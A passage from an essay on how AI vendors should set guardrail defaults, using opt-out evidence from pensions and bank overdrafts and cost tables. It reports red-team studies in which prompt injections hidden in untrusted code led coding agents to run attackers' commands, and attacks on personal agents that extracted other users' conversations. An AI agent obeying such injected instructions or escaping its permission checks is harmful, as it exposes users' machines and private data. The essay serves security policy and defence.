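In practice *F*, *b* and *c* rise together, because a control that interrupts people's work also annoys the people who need it. A developer who gets tired of one control may also turn off several at once, for example by using the Claude Code mode that bypasses every permission check. The calculation doesn't include the loss of those other controls.

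### When the people in need are the ones who opt out

The invented numbers are based on the assumption that deployers who need the control are less likely to turn it off than those who don't. But under a US banking rule, the customers who needed protection were more likely to give it up. From 2010, banks could charge a fee for an overdraft at a cash machine or on a one-off debit-card payment only if the customer had agreed to the overdraft service. Without that agreement, the bank would normally decline the transaction. Regulators mainly wanted to protect people who overdrew repeatedly, and they cited the pension studies as a reason to expect most customers to keep the default.

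*When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) reports that a few months later, 53% of customers at one large bank who used to overdraw at least ten times a year had left the default, compared with 41% of those who overdrew four to nine times and 21% of those who did so less often. Some frequent overdrafters may have had good reasons to leave, but in a 2012 survey that Willis cites, more than 75% of people who had overdrawn in the past year said they would rather have a card payment declined than pay a $35 fee.

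Willis blames the banks, which earned a lot from overdraft fees. They sent out stamped reply cards, added a button to cash machines and called frequent overdrafters. Willis concludes that a protective default will fail if a firm has both a motive to oppose it and access to the customers, and the customers find the choice confusing and are unsure what they want.

A vendor has little reason to undermine a guardrail it chose freely, but it might undermine one it adopted because of a law, particularly if it earns more when its agent runs without interruption. It could do this through the settings page and the wording of the prompts, which it controls. But *b* can exceed *c* even if the vendor doesn't oppose the guardrail. A developer who runs a coding agent all day sees more prompts than one who tries it once, and also gives the agent more chances to delete something valuable.

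People can also leave a default without knowing what it does for them, which Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021), in *Rethinking Nudge*, call "uninformed opt-out". They argue that a default can become easier to abandon when it takes a lot of effort to understand. The forum answer about Microsoft's sample chatbot lets an engineer copy the setting that removes the login without finding out which documents the login was protecting. A sentence next to the setting, listing what strangers will be able to read, would probably help more than another page in the manual.

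### Harm to third parties and other omissions

*H* counts only the deployer's own loss. If a chatbot leaks customer records, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in its settings. Including their losses can reverse the answer, as the last two rows of this table show.

| Change to the starting numbers | Cost if off by default | Cost if on by default |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | 1.63 |
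| Opt-out rates from the bank (*b* = 0.53, *c* = 0.21) | 8.00 | 6.01 |
| *b* = 0.75 | 8.00 | 8.13 |
| *H* = 5 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| *H* = 5, plus a loss of 20 to third parties | 2.00 | 0.88 |

When an unprotected deployer loses only 5, a vendor that considers only deployers should leave the control off by default. It should be on by default if each unprotected deployer also causes other people a loss of 20. Deployers who suffer little of the harm have little reason to keep the control on, so letting them opt out may give them too much freedom. This supports blocks that no deployer can remove, such as the Gemini API's block on content that endangers children.

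The calculation also assumes that the control works perfectly, places no burden on the people who need it and takes no time to switch on or off. It adds up average losses, so a thousand small accidents count the same as one disaster with the same total loss.

Vendors will find some of the numbers hard to obtain. A company that hosts its software can count how many customers change a setting, but it usually can't tell which of them needed the control. It also can't observe *a* and *b* in the same customer, because the control starts either on or off. It could estimate both by randomly assigning defaults to new customers. That would be acceptable for a minor prompt or a filter for rude language, but hard to defend for a login requirement.

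### Making the deployer choose

A vendor can also set no default and make the deployer choose. The best evidence on this approach also comes from pensions. Until November 1997, a large US financial company asked new employees to return a form within 30 days stating whether they wanted to join its pension plan. Only about 5% failed to return it. The company then switched to telephone enrolment, mainly for convenience, and employees who did nothing stayed out of the plan.

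*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, by Carroll, Choi and colleagues, compares people hired before and after a company replaced its savings plan enrolment form with telephone enrolment. Three months after hiring, enrolment was 28 percentage points higher among those who had received the form. The later group took about thirty months to reach the savings rates that the earlier group had chosen at the start. The company also made the plan more attractive at the time of the switch, so the form's true effect may have been larger. But the form came in a packet with others that the law required, and staff chased anyone who didn't return it. A vendor can't count on the same cooperation unless its software requires an answer before it will start.

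Carroll and colleagues also built a mathematical model of when to force employees to choose a savings rate. In the model, the further the default rate is from the one that suits an employee, the more the employee loses each period. Changing the rate takes effort, more at some times than others, and employees tend to procrastinate. For a procrastinator, a moderately bad default can be worse than a terrible one, because the terrible one makes them change it immediately.

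This may also be true of some AI settings. Microsoft's sample chatbot works with its document-permissions field blank, so an engineer can put off filling it in forever. If the chatbot didn't work until the field was filled in, the engineer would probably do so that day.

In the model, a default in the middle of the range is best when people have similar needs and procrastinate little. When needs vary widely but procrastination is mild, a default towards one end can work better, because people whose needs are far from it change it quickly and the others can wait for a convenient time. Forced choice is best for people who procrastinate a lot, especially if their needs differ.

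In the model, people know what suits them. Carroll and colleagues think this is roughly true of how much employees should save but not of how they should invest, so they suggest making employees choose a savings rate while the money goes into a default fund. Guardrails could work similarly. A deployer knows whether a chatbot is for staff or the public, and whether children will use it, but may not know which severity threshold a filter needs. A setup program could ask about the audience and use the answer to set the login and the filters. In their secure-by-design guidance, CISA and its partners similarly recommend ready-made templates for different levels of risk and having administrators set a strong password during installation.

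Forced choice has drawbacks too. Suppose answering the question imposes a loss of 0.05 on every deployer, and 20% of those who don't need the control choose it anyway. With the other starting numbers unchanged, forced choice produces a smaller loss than starting with the control on only if fewer than 14% of those who need the control decline it. The actual share may be higher, since people installing software want to get it running and may pick whichever answer seems quickest. They also have to answer before they have used the product, when they know least about what it will do.

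### Penalty defaults and gated opt-outs

Vendors can also set a default that they expect some deployers to change. In a 1989 article on contract law, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner called this a *penalty default*, a rule that at least one party dislikes and that gives that party a reason to reveal something the other doesn't know. One of their examples is the rule that a carrier who delivers late doesn't have to pay for unusual losses unless the customer warned of them. A customer whose mill can't run without a replacement part therefore has a reason to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more.

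OpenClaw rejects outside connections that lack a login, which has a similar effect. An owner who needs the agent on only one machine can leave the setting alone. An owner who wants to reach it from elsewhere has to change the setting, and the software can require a login at that point. Unlike an ordinary protective default, this one therefore still provides protection after an owner changes it.

Microsoft's gated opt-out for its main content filters also requires applicants to reveal information. Approval requirements reduce both *b* and *c*. If they reduced *b* to 0.02 and *c* to 0.05, the cost of starting with the control on would fall from 1.63 to 1.06. But if the loss *H* were 20 instead of 100, the gate would have a slightly higher cost than an ordinary opt-out (0.90 against 0.83), because it would force the control on many people who don't need it, while preventing only a fairly small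 harm. Gates therefore make the most sense when the harm is severe or falls on other people.

How well a gate works depends on whom the vendor lets through. The law firm that needs to summarise a bomb threat, for example, may have no Microsoft account team to ask for approval. The vendor also has to pay staff to review applications, and it can't enforce the gate on software people run themselves.

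Vendors can slow people down when they try to leave a default, without judging their reasons. Willis discusses making people spend time with a default before they can leave it, and delaying the benefits of leaving. A coding agent could let developers bypass its permission checks for only one session at a time, so that a hurried decision doesn't carry over to later sessions.

### Defaults that change with use

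A vendor can start with narrow permissions and let the developer expand them. A coding agent might start with permission to edit files in one project, and ask before it uses the network or touches another directory. When it asks, the developer knows the task and why the agent is requesting access, which they couldn't have known during setup.

Permissions become a risk when they accumulate and nobody removes them, like the broad rules that Claude Code saves when developers click "don't ask again". Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, expect the same problem with any permission system for agents, because people tend to grant too much. They recommend permissions that are specific, easy to understand and tied to behaviour the user can see. Permissions could also expire if the agent hasn't used them for a month. CISA suggests that vendors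 publish figures on unused permissions and alert administrators to them, though people can start to ignore repeated alerts.

Separate defaults for trials and live services would address the student's laptop and the company's chatbot more directly. If only 0.5% of trial installations need a login, and the other numbers stay the same, the loss is 0.75 with the login on by default and 0.40 with it off. If half of live services need one, the loss is 5.35 with it on and 40 with it off. A vendor that uses one default for both, as Mage AI did for laptops and cloud servers, therefore gives one group the setting with the higher loss.

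It is harder to tell when a trial has ended. A "production mode" that deployers must switch on would make every protection in it opt-in, and a chatbot that works well in a trial can gain customers without anyone changing its mode. A better signal would be an event that the software can detect, such as a connection from another machine or a second user account. Where the software can't detect such events, as with Ollama's container, I would accept some annoyance on laptops, because an open server can harm a company much more than entering a password inconveniences a student.

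### Objections to strict defaults

Critics of strict defaults worry that a partial control can make people careless. Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four personal agents, using the recommended settings where possible. One agent, NVIDIA's NemoClaw, is a wrapper that runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. It stopped four of the five attacks that a sandbox should prevent, all of which had worked on OpenClaw alone. But 11 of the 16 attacks still succeeded, including one that extracted other users' conversations. An owner who knew only that the agent had a sandbox might let several people use it for private matters.

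This drawback is real, but it has to be very large to outweigh the benefit. If the control in the earlier example prevented only half the losses and led deployers to take more risks, their risks would have to grow by about 80% before having the control on by default became the more expensive choice. Vendors can reduce the problem by describing each control narrowly and listing what it doesn't cover. The "read-only" label on Anthropic's Postgres sample could easily have given deployers false confidence.

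Strict defaults might also help vendors shift blame, because once a deployer has turned off a control, the vendor can call any accident the deployer's fault. Vendors already do this with opt-in controls. CISA describes manufacturers explaining that a customer was compromised because it hadn't enabled a security feature. A control that starts on leaves fewer deployers open to that accusation, since they don't have to find the setting themselves. The concern about blame is fairer when the default is so disruptive that deployers have to turn it off to get any work done. Publishing the opt-out rate would help outsiders judge whether a default is too disruptive, because a control that half of all deployers disable probably has a design problem.

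A shared default can also fail for every deployer at once, because an attacker who finds a way past one vendor's standard filter can use it against everyone who kept that filter. Deployers who chose their own controls would have different weaknesses. The cost comparison doesn't capture this risk because it only adds up averages. However, leaving a control off is also a shared setting, and it exposes deployers without an attacker having to find a bypass. It is better to share the rule but vary the details, as device makers do when they give each device a unique password. For the most serious harms, a second control of a different kind would still work if the first one failed.

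Vendors worry, more practically, that users will leave for a less strict competitor. Users who need the control and leave lose its protection, just as if they had turned it off. In the starting example, about 64% of the deployers who need the control could leave for an unprotected product before a strict default did more harm than good. The objection is therefore mostly about the vendor's income. The vendor loses the sale, while deployers and their customers suffer most of the harm that a looser default causes. A vendor acting alone may therefore choose a looser default than it would if its competitors had to meet the same standard. CISA acknowledges that secure design may increase development costs, but argues that it lowers later maintenance and repair costs. There seems to be no public count of customers lost by an AI vendor because it made a guardrail stricter.

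Volunteers who maintain free software have to build safe defaults in their own time. Nanobot, a small open-source agent that Pirch and colleagues also tested, has a sandbox that works only on Linux. Its developers leave it off by default so that the software behaves the same on Windows and macOS. Building and supporting a sandbox for all three systems would be a lot of work for a small project. But the developers could turn the existing one on for Linux users and tell everyone else that the agent is running without a sandbox. Other safe defaults, such as listening only on the local machine, need hardly any code. Companies that build products on a volunteer's project could pay for the defaults that take more work, and CISA asks companies to contribute to the open-source software they use.

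### Flaws that no setting can repair

Pirch and colleagues argue that "security should not depend on user expertise". They tested recommended settings because a typical user would run those, and they think a system should be reasonably safe without special configuration. Someone who installs an agent to manage a calendar can't be expected to understand containers and network addresses.

AI Now, a US research institute, doubts that any configuration can make some uses of agents safe. In a demonstration it published in July 2026, two of its researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, had agents from Anthropic and OpenAI check untrusted open-source code for security problems, a use that vendors often advertise. Instructions hidden in the material led the agents to run an attacker's commands on the user's machine, and the existing safeguards didn't prevent this. AI Now attributes the failure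 to language models' inability to reliably distinguish information from instructions. It thinks that deployers "will struggle to fully resolve problems that stem from the model's design", and that approval fatigue will keep human approval from solving them.

Pirch and colleagues agree with AI Now that current models can't reliably separate data from instructions, so they want software outside the model to enforce the limits. The two groups disagree more about what such software can achieve. Pirch and colleagues expect established methods from operating systems, such as sandboxes and minimal permissions, to prevent many attacks, though they accept that some abilities remain unsafe by design. AI Now advises organisations not to use agents at all in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure.

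One demonstration proves that an attack is possible but doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. The newest Claude models in auto mode resisted every injection in Trajectory Labs' tests, but those tests used a fixed set of scenarios, and an attacker can keep trying new ones. A low attack success rate may be good enough for a company that can restore its code from a backup, but it may not be for a power station, where *H* is so large that even a rare failure outweighs the agent's benefits.

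AI Now's warning also suggests a default for ordinary deployers. It describes the danger of an agent that reads material from strangers and can also run any command or reach sensitive systems. A vendor can't fix the model by changing settings, but it can ship the agent with only one of those abilities turned on. An agent that reviews strangers' code could start in a sandbox with no network access and no saved passwords. Hidden instructions might still mislead it into calling dangerous code safe, so a deployer would need to check its verdict another way before running the code.
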